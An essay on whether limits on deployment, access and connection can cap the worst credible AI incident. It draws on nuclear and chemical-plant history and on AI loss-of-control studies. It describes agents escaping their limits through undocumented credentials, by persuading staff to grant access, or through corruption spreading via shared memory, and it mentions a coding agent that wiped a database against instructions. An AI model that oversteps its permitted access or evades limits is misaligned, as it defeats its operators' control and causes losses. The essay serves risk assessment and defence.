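# Can limits on access and connection bound the worst credible AI incident?

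## What it means to bound the worst credible AI incident

The worst credible AI incident is the most severe failure of an AI system that an assessor judges plausible enough to plan for. A company, insurer or regulator that knew its size would know how much harm to prepare for. One way to keep it small is to limit where people use the system, what it can access, and how closely it connects to other systems, without changing the system itself. Engineers, financial economists and AI safety researchers differ on whether such limits reliably cap the harm.

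A company might let an AI system handle customer service. The system reads a complaint, looks up the account and pays a refund if it finds the complaint justified. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes such a system, connected to the customer database, the billing system and the service that records what each customer is entitled to. The system can move money in the customer's favour and change the records. What is the most harm it could do?

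The obvious answer is the largest refund it can issue. That answer fails as soon as the system can issue two.

### Severity, probability and expected loss

Severity is the size of the harm if the incident happens, measured in money, deaths, people affected or difficulty of recovery. Probability is how likely the incident is. Risk combines the two, as defined in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assessor does better to record severity and probability separately, as in the worked illustration in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), because a company can change one without changing the other. For example, better training may make an AI system issue wrong refunds less often, but it doesn't reduce the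 loss if the system still fails and pays every claim it receives. A daily limit in the payment service reduces that loss without making errors less frequent.

Expected loss is the average that results from weighting each possible loss by its probability. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

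Blast radius is everything one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorization is needed. For the refund system, it is the accounts and money within reach. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, calculate the probability of harm in an episode as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of consequential steps. When *h* is small, letting the system take twice as many steps before anyone reviews its work nearly doubles the chance of harm.

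An average like this is useful for setting prices and reserves, but it is a poor guide to the worst incident. In a simulated example by Nagaraj and Lee, the loss at the 99.9th percentile is 210 times the expected loss. They chose the inputs for illustration, so 210 is not a forecast, but the reason for the gap is general. A single attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who would undo them, and widen the attacker's reach at once. An assessor who estimates these three factors separately and multiplies them will miss that they can rise together. The 99.9th percentile is not a ceiling either, because one case in a thousand is worse and the percentile doesn't limit how much worse.

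A bound is a stated upper limit on severity, together with the assumptions under which it holds. For the refund system, the bound might be that the company cannot lose more than its daily limit in a day, provided that the payment service counts every refund before paying it and that the system has no other way to move money. The figure means little without those assumptions. A bound must also state its unit. A limit on refunds does not limit how many home addresses the system discloses, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate turns an exposed customer record into dollars. Lost money can also be repaid, whereas nobody can make a leaked record secret again. The company therefore needs a bound for each kind of harm, or it has to admit that it has bounded only one.

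Anyone can imagine an incident worse than losing the daily limit. For example, the system might persuade the finance director to wire out the company's cash, and the bank might then fail. An assessor who plans for everything imaginable can't set any bound, so someone has to separate credible incidents from merely conceivable ones, as nuclear engineers do when they choose the accidents a plant must withstand. For the refund system, a reasonable candidate for the worst credible incident is that it pays every claim in full until the daily limit stops it. That choice is a judgement about the world, and if it is wrong, the bound will be wrong too. If the assessor dismisses a second route to the money as too far-fetched, for instance, the bound will leave out any losses through that route.

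### What surrounds the system

The refund system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, often many in a row, with little human review between them. It would not be an agent if it only recommended refunds to a clerk.

An AI system's deployment scope covers where people use it, for what task, how many users it has and how many copies are running. A system that handles refunds for a national chain has a larger scope than one that handles them for a single shop. The task matters as much as the place. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on how people might lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare a system that scans archive documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets. A malfunction in the second system is likely to do more damage, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen.

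An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system could affect the world, such as internet access or, here, the connection to the billing system. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a particular way. In this example, the agent may read bills but not alter them. Stix and colleagues point out that neither is useful without the other. A system can't post on a social media site if it can open the site but lacks permission to post, or if it has permission but no way to open the site. Under the security principle of least privilege, the company should give the agent only the access its task requires.

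The remaining terms describe what happens beyond the agent. Coupling is how directly and quickly a failure in one system forces a change in another. It is tight when there is little room to intervene, for example when the billing system sends each refund to the bank immediately, and looser if refunds wait overnight for a clerk to review them. A cascade is a sequence in which one system's failure causes the next, as when the agent records a return that never took place and the stock system then sells goods that are not on the shelf. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, supplier or component, without one failure causing another. A faulty update to one language model could make the refund agents of many retailers overpay on the same morning, even if those retailers have never dealt with each other.

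### Three ways past an apparent limit

The agent may have more access than anyone has documented. Suppose the refund tool has a strict limit, but its login also opens the entitlements service, where the agent can grant credit without limit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that blast radius depends on everything an agent can effectively do, including through its credentials, its network routes and any other service that will act on its behalf. An inventory of the tools named in the agent's instructions will miss much of that. Jarmak's direct support for the containment advice is two practitioners' first-hand accounts, which show that such failures occur but not how often.

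Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar point from banking. Banks count part of an unused credit line as exposure because borrowers tend to draw on it just when they get into trouble. Unused permissions should be counted in the same way because an attack may activate them. As one remedy, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* ties human approval to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool is used, so an agent can't avoid review by using a differently named tool or making a series of small payments. This covers payments, but the agent's ability to read and repeat customer records needs a separate limit.

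Harm can also spread to connected systems that the agent had no permission to touch. *Airlock* (2026) examines a running smart-home service in which a corrupted schedule entry passed into an assistant's shared memory and from there into every later turn. By the time an alert fired, the corruption had reached actions that the service had not yet issued. Stopping the source then would not have been enough, because containment must reach each affected device before that device acts. The corruption did not reach the home's separate automation, and this is evidence from only one service, but the refund agent is vulnerable to the same kind of spread. If it writes in a shared record that a customer is owed a full refund, any other agent that reads the record may act on it, using its own permissions and staying within its own limits.

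Many copies of an agent may also share the same fault. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose a ceiling on what a customer-facing agent may do without a human's approval, and a second ceiling on its total over a period, because many small actions can add up to a large loss. A vendor's update to a shared model would plausibly shift every agent built on it at once, so they also want firms to monitor the total across agents. They have not tested this proposal as a control. The reasoning seems right, because even if every retailer's daily limit holds, the combined loss can approach the sum of all the limits. That sum is a bound, but no single retailer can calculate it, since none of them knows how many others rely on the same model.

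Cutting connections between systems can stop a failure from spreading, but it doesn't fix a flaw they all share. Using different models helps with shared flaws, though less than one might hope. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents that defer to one another more under stress start to err together even when they share no underlying AI model.

### Why limits of this kind appeal

Predicting what an AI system will do requires knowing what it can do and what it tends to do. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which abilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Limits on deployment, affordances and permissions let a policymaker act before researchers settle these questions. The payment service can enforce the daily limit without establishing whether the agent was careless, deceived or hostile, or how confident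 it was. Aldridge and Krawciw count the last point as an advantage over controls that trigger on low confidence, because an agent can be confident and wrong.

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference between good behaviour and an enforced limit. They gave six language models an ordinary support request, after which a user claimed to have a manager's verbal approval and pressed them to delete some accounts. With every tool available, the models avoided the deletion and also refused or escalated the request in 58.3 percent of 60 runs. Without access to the administrator's tools, they did both in all 60, and a model that had tried to delete the accounts could not have succeeded. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes the access system, and they simulated the part that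 grants or denies permission. Their result shows that the rule worked as written in a test program, but not that it would hold in a live payment system.

Some designers go further and speak of guarantees. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) attributes the fully automatic mode of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to a sandbox (an enclosed environment) that "guarantees bounded damage". *Bounded Agents* (2026) contains a proof in which each resource has a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage it could contribute, and each agent has a budget. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is within its scope and the weight fits within its remaining budget. Since delegation can only narrow the scope and use up the budget, a helper never has a larger blast radius than the agent that called it. The proof requires the infrastructure to deduct each use before the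 action executes. It also takes the weights as given, so if someone sets the billing system's weight too low, an agent could lose more money than the budget was meant to allow, even though the theorem still holds.

The approach still requires some predictions, mostly about the AI system's surroundings. It also requires predicting that the system will not gain further access by persuading an employee to grant it or by finding a way around the limit. Stix and colleagues think future systems might do both. Tight limits also have a drawback, because an agent that can reach very little is not much use to the company, which bought it to pay refunds.

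### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that limiting what an AI agent can access limits the harm it can do, because an agent with no path to a resource cannot damage it, whatever the agent is trying to do. A second is that harm spreads between connected systems, so even a sound limit on one deployment can fail to bound the total loss. A third is that the limits will not last, because companies and states gain by loosening them and more capable systems may get around them. Stix and colleagues hold this view but still advise imposing limits now. A fourth is that severity has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total loss. On this view, an assessor can estimate how often losses will exceed a given size but cannot name a size they will never exceed.

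These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can know what a deployed system can reach, and what could follow, well enough to state the maximum harm and not only the odds of exceeding a given level. The second is whether the harm stays within the deployment where it begins. The third is whether the limits will still be in force when the systems are more capable and there is more money to be made by lifting the limits.

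## How worst-case scenarios are constructed

An assessor has to construct the worst credible incident for a new system, because nobody can look it up. Most methods involve the same five decisions. The assessor chooses which harm to count, lists the failures that could start an incident, decides which safeguards to assume have failed, traces what happens next, and sets aside anything too unlikely to plan for.

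Take the refund agent again, with invented figures. The company measures an incident by the money lost in a day. A faulty update makes the agent approve every claim, and the payment service is set to stop paying at $20,000. If the assessor assumes that this limit works, the worst day costs $20,000. If she assumes that it fails too, the loss is whatever customers can claim before someone notices, perhaps $2 million. She might then decide that it isn't credible for both to fail on the same day, and go back to $20,000. The agent is the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes from her assumption about the limit.

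Nuclear engineers spent decades arguing about which safeguards to trust and which accidents to call credible. Their arguments show how much each judgement can change the estimate of the worst case.

### A reactor with and without its containment

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. Congress had asked for the study while preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, according to the study's abstract. They assumed it was 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power.

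In the worst case, the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water. The emergency cooling then fails, and so does the containment, the heavy shell that keeps radioactive material inside. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also includes 43,000 injuries.

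Some accounts say that the hypothetical reactor had no containment building, whereas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that the containment failed. Either way, the analysts did not count on containment to reduce the release, and that assumption mattered more than any other. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that engineers of the time had expected containment to hold everything in, so they considered even the worst accident to have no consequences. Trusting the containment therefore changed the worst case from 3,400 deaths to none.

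The AEC polled experts and put the probability of the severe accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would know it. Critics of nuclear power quoted the death toll, while the AEC quoted the probability.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked the AEC to update the study. Wellock calls the request a major mistake, because the new estimates were worse. Reactors had grown, and a larger reactor produces more radioactive material that can escape. The Environment & Society Portal gives the revised figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. Wellock confirms that the estimates rose, and why, but he doesn't give the numbers, and the AEC chose not to publish the update, so the 45,000 deserves less confidence than the 3,400. Still, a worst case that depends on size can become obsolete, as the 1957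 figure did when companies built bigger reactors.

Reactor designers meanwhile worked from a different kind of worst case, the design-basis accident. This is a serious event, such as a sudden loss of cooling water from a broken pipe, that nobody expects during a plant's life but that the plant must withstand without exceeding limits on the harm outside its fence. The designer assumes that the pipe breaks, and usually that one other component fails, and then shows that the remaining safeguards keep the release within the limit. WASH-740 started from the same loss of cooling water but assumed that the safeguards failed as well. A design-basis analysis assumes that the remaining safeguards work, so it can't show how bad the accident would be if they failed.

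Regulators preferred this approach partly because they had no reliable probabilities. According to an early reactor-siting document in the NRC's files, the technology did not yet allow anyone to quantify all the factors that mattered for safety.

### Ruling accidents out

In 1966, reviewers of two proposed nuclear plants realised that if cooling failed in one of the new, larger reactors, the molten core might burn through its vessel and then breach the containment. Until then, they had treated the containment as a separate line of defence.

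Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric, which built reactors, proposed instead making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown need not be considered credible, and an AEC task force agreed. A 1965 draft of the design rules had required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". An industry association said that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

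This reasoning is close to circular. The engineers excluded a meltdown from the credible accidents because they trusted the cooling system, which gave them less reason to ask what would happen if the cooling failed.

The available estimates of the chance of a major accident differed too much to settle the matter. For the 1964–65 update, a contractor worked from sparse operating data and expected at most one major accident for every 500 years that a reactor runs. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two a year. A second estimate, based on failure data and judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

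A later dispute shows where such tiny numbers come from. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, considered what would happen if a reactor had an ordinary upset, such as losing its water supply, and then failed to shut down. Such upsets happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every thousand times it was needed. At those rates, 1,000 reactors would have one such accident a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four reactor makers argued that the event was not credible. Experts in three countries put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

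Epler's estimate included common-cause failures. Suppose a shutdown system has four relays, any one of which can stop the reactor, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in a trillion demands. If they share a manufacturing defect, the chance that all four fail is close to the chance of the defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

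The dispute pushed AEC staff to state an informal target of one in a million for a major accident, and one in 10 million for any single scenario. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such targets. With 1,000 reactors running, an event with a probability of one in 10 million per reactor per year would be expected only once in 10,000 years. Yet the AEC left the most severe class of accident out of its environmental statements because it judged the probability to be one in 100 million. The newly created Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed it for more than judgement.

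The AEC responded with the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975. The study used fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into the component failures that must combine to cause it, and calculated the probability of an accident from the probabilities of those failures. Critics attacked its data and calculations so fiercely that the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that same year. This record suggests that fault trees are better at finding weak points than at producing a reliable overall probability.

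In March 2011 a tsunami roughly 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The operator had prepared for one of 5.7 metres. Seawater flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, several reactors lost power at once, and three cores melted. The plant had spare generators, but nearly all were vulnerable to the same flood. Much of the safety argument had relied on the mistaken judgement that such a wave was too unlikely to plan for.

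After Fukushima, regulators kept the cut-off for deciding what a plant's installed safety systems must withstand, but they also required operators to plan for events beyond it. In 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to prepare for an external event worse than their plants' design assumed, including a loss of all alternating-current power at every reactor on a site.

### The largest vessel

American chemical plants follow a rule that leaves much less room for dispute. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) require the owner of a plant holding more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance to work out a worst-case release. Under section 68.25, the owner starts with the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe and, for a toxic gas, assumes that all of it escapes over ten minutes. A tank containing 90 tonnes of chlorine would therefore release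 nine tonnes a minute.

The rule also specifies the weather conditions. By default, the owner assumes a wind of 1.5 metres per second in very stable air, which disperses gas slowly. The temperature used is the highest of the past three years. The owner then calculates how far the gas travels before it thins to a specified concentration and estimates how many people live within that distance. A smaller vessel is the worst case if its contents would reach further, for example because it stands closer to the fence.

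For the worst case, owners may count only passive safeguards, which work without human action, machinery or any other input of energy. An earth bank around a tank qualifies if it would survive the accident, but an alarm or automatic shut-off does not. Owners must also describe a milder, more likely accident, for which they may count active safeguards too. Nobody has to estimate the probability of the worst case, so a manufacturer can't dismiss it by citing a probability like one in 400 trillion.

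But the rule has a weakness. The owner can't take account of an alarm that works most of the time, but may take account of written procedures that limit how much a vessel holds. If the plant's instructions limit the 90-tonne tank to 60 tonnes, the worst case falls to 60 tonnes, even though a careless operator could fill it past that limit.

The rule's larger omission concerns connections between vessels. The EPA, which administers the rule, advises owners to count only one of two vessels joined by a closed valve. The EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* adds that models need not consider how releases from several vessels might compound. Ten 90-tonne tanks standing side by side therefore have the same official worst case as one. Primatech, a consultancy, reports that the EPA has asked for comments on whether counting everything in one location would better represent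 the true worst case. The rule makes plants easy to compare, but its figure describes a standard release from one vessel and is not an upper limit on harm from the whole site.

Someone assessing an AI agent could learn from both the strengths and the weaknesses of the chemical rule. The money and data the agent can reach correspond to the contents of a tank. A monitor that halts odd refunds is like an alarm, because it has to detect something and respond. A separate bank account that never holds more than $20,000 is like a small tank, provided that nothing refills it automatically. An assessor who followed the chemical rule would count the small account as a limit on the loss and ignore the monitor. She would also leave out other agents drawing on other accounts, just as the rule leaves out the other nine tanks.

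### Pricing scenarios of lost control

AI has no standard trigger comparable to a broken cooling pipe. Stix and colleagues started by searching 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated the events leading to the outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from two international expert reports, an EU code and a US bill.

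They then found that only 12 of the outcomes were concrete enough to price. For half of these they found an existing cost estimate for the same or a similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations. Two scenarios involved failures of critical infrastructure, two involved engineered pandemics, and four ended in human extinction. The others were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

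Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They call an event a "deviation" if it causes a loss of less than $1.4 billion, as when a coding agent wiped a company's database against instructions. Events above that threshold are "bounded" loss of control if they fall short of an existential catastrophe, and "strict" loss of control otherwise. Eight of the scenarios were bounded, and the four extinction scenarios were strict.

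The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The assessment set a lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so they used the highest one available. The lower threshold would have produced the same counts, because even the least expensive of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion.

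The axes are a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues converted dollars into points with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $550 trillion scores 100 and a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62. Each tenfold increase in cost adds only about seven points, so the $30 billion scenario scores 71, even though the $550 trillion assigned to extinction is some 18,000 times larger. A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to show such different sums together, but it makes the differences between them look small.

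They also used the same dollar figure for both axes, severity and persistence, reasoning that disasters which last longer usually cost more and that scenario writers seldom say how hard the harm would be to stop. They accept that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy and describe the graph as experimental. But because each scenario gets the same score on both axes, a short, ruinous blackout and a slow leak that nobody can plug would appear at the same point on the graph if they cost the same.

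The word "bounded" could also mislead. Stix and colleagues use it for harm that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost, not for harm with an established upper limit. Their category runs from $1.4 billion to nearly $550 trillion, a range of almost 400,000 to one.

Stix and colleagues left out 28 scenarios, some because they thought a single estimate would be meaningless given the uncertainty. They set aside the gradual disempowerment of humanity for a similar reason. The cost of extinction, by contrast, is easy to estimate once one has a value for everything, and they acknowledge that this may have given extinction more weight. These choices are sensible for drawing a graph of costs but would be a poor basis for deciding which disasters to prepare for, because a vague scenario can still be both likely and severe. Stix and colleagues also don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios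 is, so one can't tell from their taxonomy which of the 12 is the worst credible one.

### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have also set thresholds. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later revised the act to follow California's law more closely, so the final version may not use the figure of 100.

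Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a "systemic risk" must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain." Stix and colleagues quote this test, which doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. The code singles out four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

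These thresholds determine which events the rules cover, but they don't limit how bad an event can be. Incidents that destroy $2 billion and $2 trillion of property are both above California's threshold. A company that reports every incident as the law requires may still not know the largest loss its system could cause. A company whose worst plausible loss is $900 million falls below California's property threshold but still has a large loss to plan for.

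Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten incidents. It worked well when an incident was severe, had a clear start and had an identifiable AI cause. It worked less well for harms that accumulate. In one case, people used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that any one image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the millions together reach four or five. SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding such cases up, although EU rules on technology failures in finance do require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

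The set of ten incidents is small, and the researchers were testing their own framework. Still, the gap is visible in the Californian wording itself, and it resembles the one in the chemical rule, which counts only one tank.

It also matters whether a trigger applies before or only after harm occurs. According to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if harm has followed. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm in most cases. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization at once. A threshold that requires harm can help investigators afterwards, but it does little to help an assessor decide what to plan for.

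### Modelling AI risk

Most work on loss of control starts with the AI model. Several leading developers have promised to test whether their models have abilities that could undermine human control. These tests help identify initiating failures because they indicate what a system could do if it misbehaved. They don't measure how large the loss would be, which also depends on what the system can reach and which safeguards hold.

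A fault tree could connect the two. For the refund agent, the event at the top of the tree might be a loss of more than $20,000 in a day, which requires the agent to approve bad claims while the payment limit fails. Suppose the chance of the agent approving bad claims is one in ten over a year, and the chance that the limit is broken when the company needs it is one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But if the same software update changes both the agent and the payment service, one mistake can cause both failures. If one bad update in five does so, the true probability may be close to one in ten times one in five, or one in 50, which is 200 times higher.

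AI makes the old difficulties with this method worse. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, objected in the 1960s that nobody could be sure a fault tree included every way a reactor might fail. A reactor's components at least have fixed functions, whereas a general-purpose agent can combine its tools in ways its owner never listed, so its fault tree is more likely to have missing branches.

Failure data are also scarce. The reactor analysts complained of too little operating experience, and an AI developer may replace a model before it has built up even that much. Because data were lacking, Stix and colleagues had to base half their cost estimates on similar disasters, and they offered no probabilities. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of agent losses includes probabilities, but they chose them for illustration.

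AI incidents also differ in kind from mechanical failures, because an attacker who controls an agent may look for ways around the safeguards, and so might a sufficiently capable AI system. The chance that a safeguard fails then depends on how hard the attacker or system tries to defeat it, and a failure rate measured in ordinary use is little help in estimating that chance. An assessor can avoid having to estimate it by assuming that the safeguard fails, as the Brookhaven analysts did with the containment. The resulting figure will be larger and easier to defend, though the company may find it too large to be useful.

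Some harms don't fit an incident model. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not establish that the chatbot harmed them, but if it did make some of them worse, there would be no single failure or moment when the harm began. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by setting a tolerable level and raising an alarm when losses exceed it. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI reports signs of mental illness among its users, while Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports how often conversations could undermine a user's autonomy, so the two figures can't be added together.

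## The view that limiting what a system can reach limits the harm

A fault tree for a general-purpose agent will probably be missing some branches. People who favour limits on access answer that the assessor doesn't need to find them all. If money can leave the company only through the payment service, the company can't lose more than the service will pay out. The assessor still has to understand the payment service, but it is far simpler than the agent.

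Engineers were limiting damage in this way long before AI agents existed.

### Least privilege and smaller tanks

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access it needs. This limits the damage from accidents and mistakes as well as from attacks. Another is to deny access unless it has been explicitly granted, so that a forgotten entry locks out a legitimate user instead of admitting an unauthorized one.

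An airline, for example, might let a reservations agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but not print the passenger list. If the police want the list, they have to ask a manager. The airline doesn't have to suspect the agent of anything to set this limit. Because he has no way to get the list, he can't hand it over by mistake or because someone has frightened him.

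Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, made a similar argument about dangerous substances. In 1977 he gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). In a later paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, he argued that a plant should use so little of a hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes. He had two disasters in mind. Plants like the one that exploded at Flixborough, England, in 1974 hold a large stock of hot, flammable liquid because little of it reacts on each pass and the rest must be recirculated. The gas that escaped at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was an intermediate product that was convenient but not essential to store. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals afterwards.

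Kletz was stricter about passive safeguards than the American chemical rule, which lets owners count them. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn prevents the fire in the first place.

The refund agent's safeguards differ in the same way. A network rule that blocks the agent from the payroll system is like the insulation, because it stays in place until an engineer switches it off to fix something else. If the company never connects the agent to payroll, there is no block to maintain. A spending cap in the payment service is weaker than either, because it depends on software counting every refund correctly and refusing any that would exceed the cap.

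Some plants need dangerous materials, just as a refund agent needs access to money. For chemicals, Kletz proposed narrowing the flow. In theory, a long tube with a bore of 5 centimetres can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If it breaks, its width limits how fast the material leaks, and someone can stop the leak by closing a valve. The total leak then depends on the tube's width and how long the valve stays open. Similarly, the most a refund agent can lose depends on how fast it can pay out money and how long it runs before someone stops it.

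### Capability without power

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this way of thinking to AI as a whole. They regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, a tool that people can and should keep under control. Much of their argument depends on distinguishing capability, which is what an AI system is able to do, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment.

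The usual fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capability from turning into power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that this is possible with a highly capable system, so they work on alignment, which aims to make a powerful system act in human interests.

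Suppose the company replaces the refund agent's model with one that is twice as good at everything. The new agent writes better letters and may spot more fraud. If the payment service still stops at the same number of refunds, the new agent can't pay out more than the old one could, so the company can use the better model without lowering the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model is often badly placed to prevent harm itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender will use it to advertise a product or steal passwords. Giving the model enough personal information to judge the sender's intentions would violate least privilege and create a new store of data to steal. They prefer to rely on later defences, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. For AI systems with consequential jobs, they recommend least privilege, actions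 that people can reverse, and circuit breakers, which stop operations automatically when some measure crosses a threshold.

The argument works best when the limit is in the same unit as the harm. A dollar limit on losses is the same however capable the agent is, but what an agent can do with permission to run code depends on how well it programs. A company that upgrades the model behind a coding agent may therefore make the agent more powerful without changing its permissions. Rising capability is harmless only if someone checks that the old limits still cover what the new model can do with the same permissions.

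The argument also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an agent might talk an employee into raising its limit. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that misbehaviour by an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, and their remedy is to spread control more widely, which amounts to a limit on deployment scope.

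### Apollo's questions

Stix and colleagues, in their report for Apollo Research, turn this approach into questions that an official or a company can ask about a particular system. They say a framework based on capabilities would be ideal, but nobody could use one yet. When they wrote, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A comparable threshold at Google DeepMind was whether a system had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither measured the risk of losing control. Developers also tend to set thresholds for one ability at a time, although several abilities might be dangerous together even when each is below its threshold.

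An administrator can usually tell more easily whether an agent can send email than whether it can deceive. Stix and colleagues therefore start with what an agent can access. The table shortens their questions and gives example answers for the refund agent.

| What to examine | Questions from Stix and colleagues | Possible answers for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Where does the system work, and on what task? Would a malfunction be severe, with little time to respond? Could it set off failures in other systems? | It handles refunds for a shop, where staff can correct many errors later. Its entries in shared customer records could mislead other software. |
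| Affordances | Does the task need this resource? What could the system do with it, including things nobody intends? Could it manipulate someone into giving it more? | It needs the billing system but not a web browser. Through the billing system it might also alter bills or read home addresses. A clerk might agree to connect a second account. |
| Permissions | What is the least that will do? Does the benefit of granting more outweigh the loss of human oversight? Could the system manipulate someone into granting more? | It may read bills and issue small refunds, but not change bank details. If it pays without a clerk's approval, people see errors only afterwards. |

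Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings. They would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For everything else, they want the review repeated at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

Some kinds of access deserve more suspicion than they usually get. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can give itself more computing resources or higher privileges, so its current permissions are a poor guide to what it could have tomorrow. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same difficulty in 1975. To find out whether a user can read a file, one has to check whether the user has access now, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change.

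The framework rests on argument, not on trials with deployed systems. Stix and colleagues think that tighter limits on access, other things being equal, are likely to reduce the likelihood, severity and duration of harm. That is plausible, but answering the framework's questions produces a list of permissions, and someone would still have to calculate the maximum loss.

### Calculating a bound

Suppose the refund agent may pay at most $200 per refund and 500 refunds a day. A person reviews its payments every day and can switch it off. Let *m* be the largest refund, *n* the most refunds in a day and *d* the number of days between reviews. Then:

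maximum direct payments between reviews = *m* × *n* × *d* = $200 × 500 × 1 = $100,000

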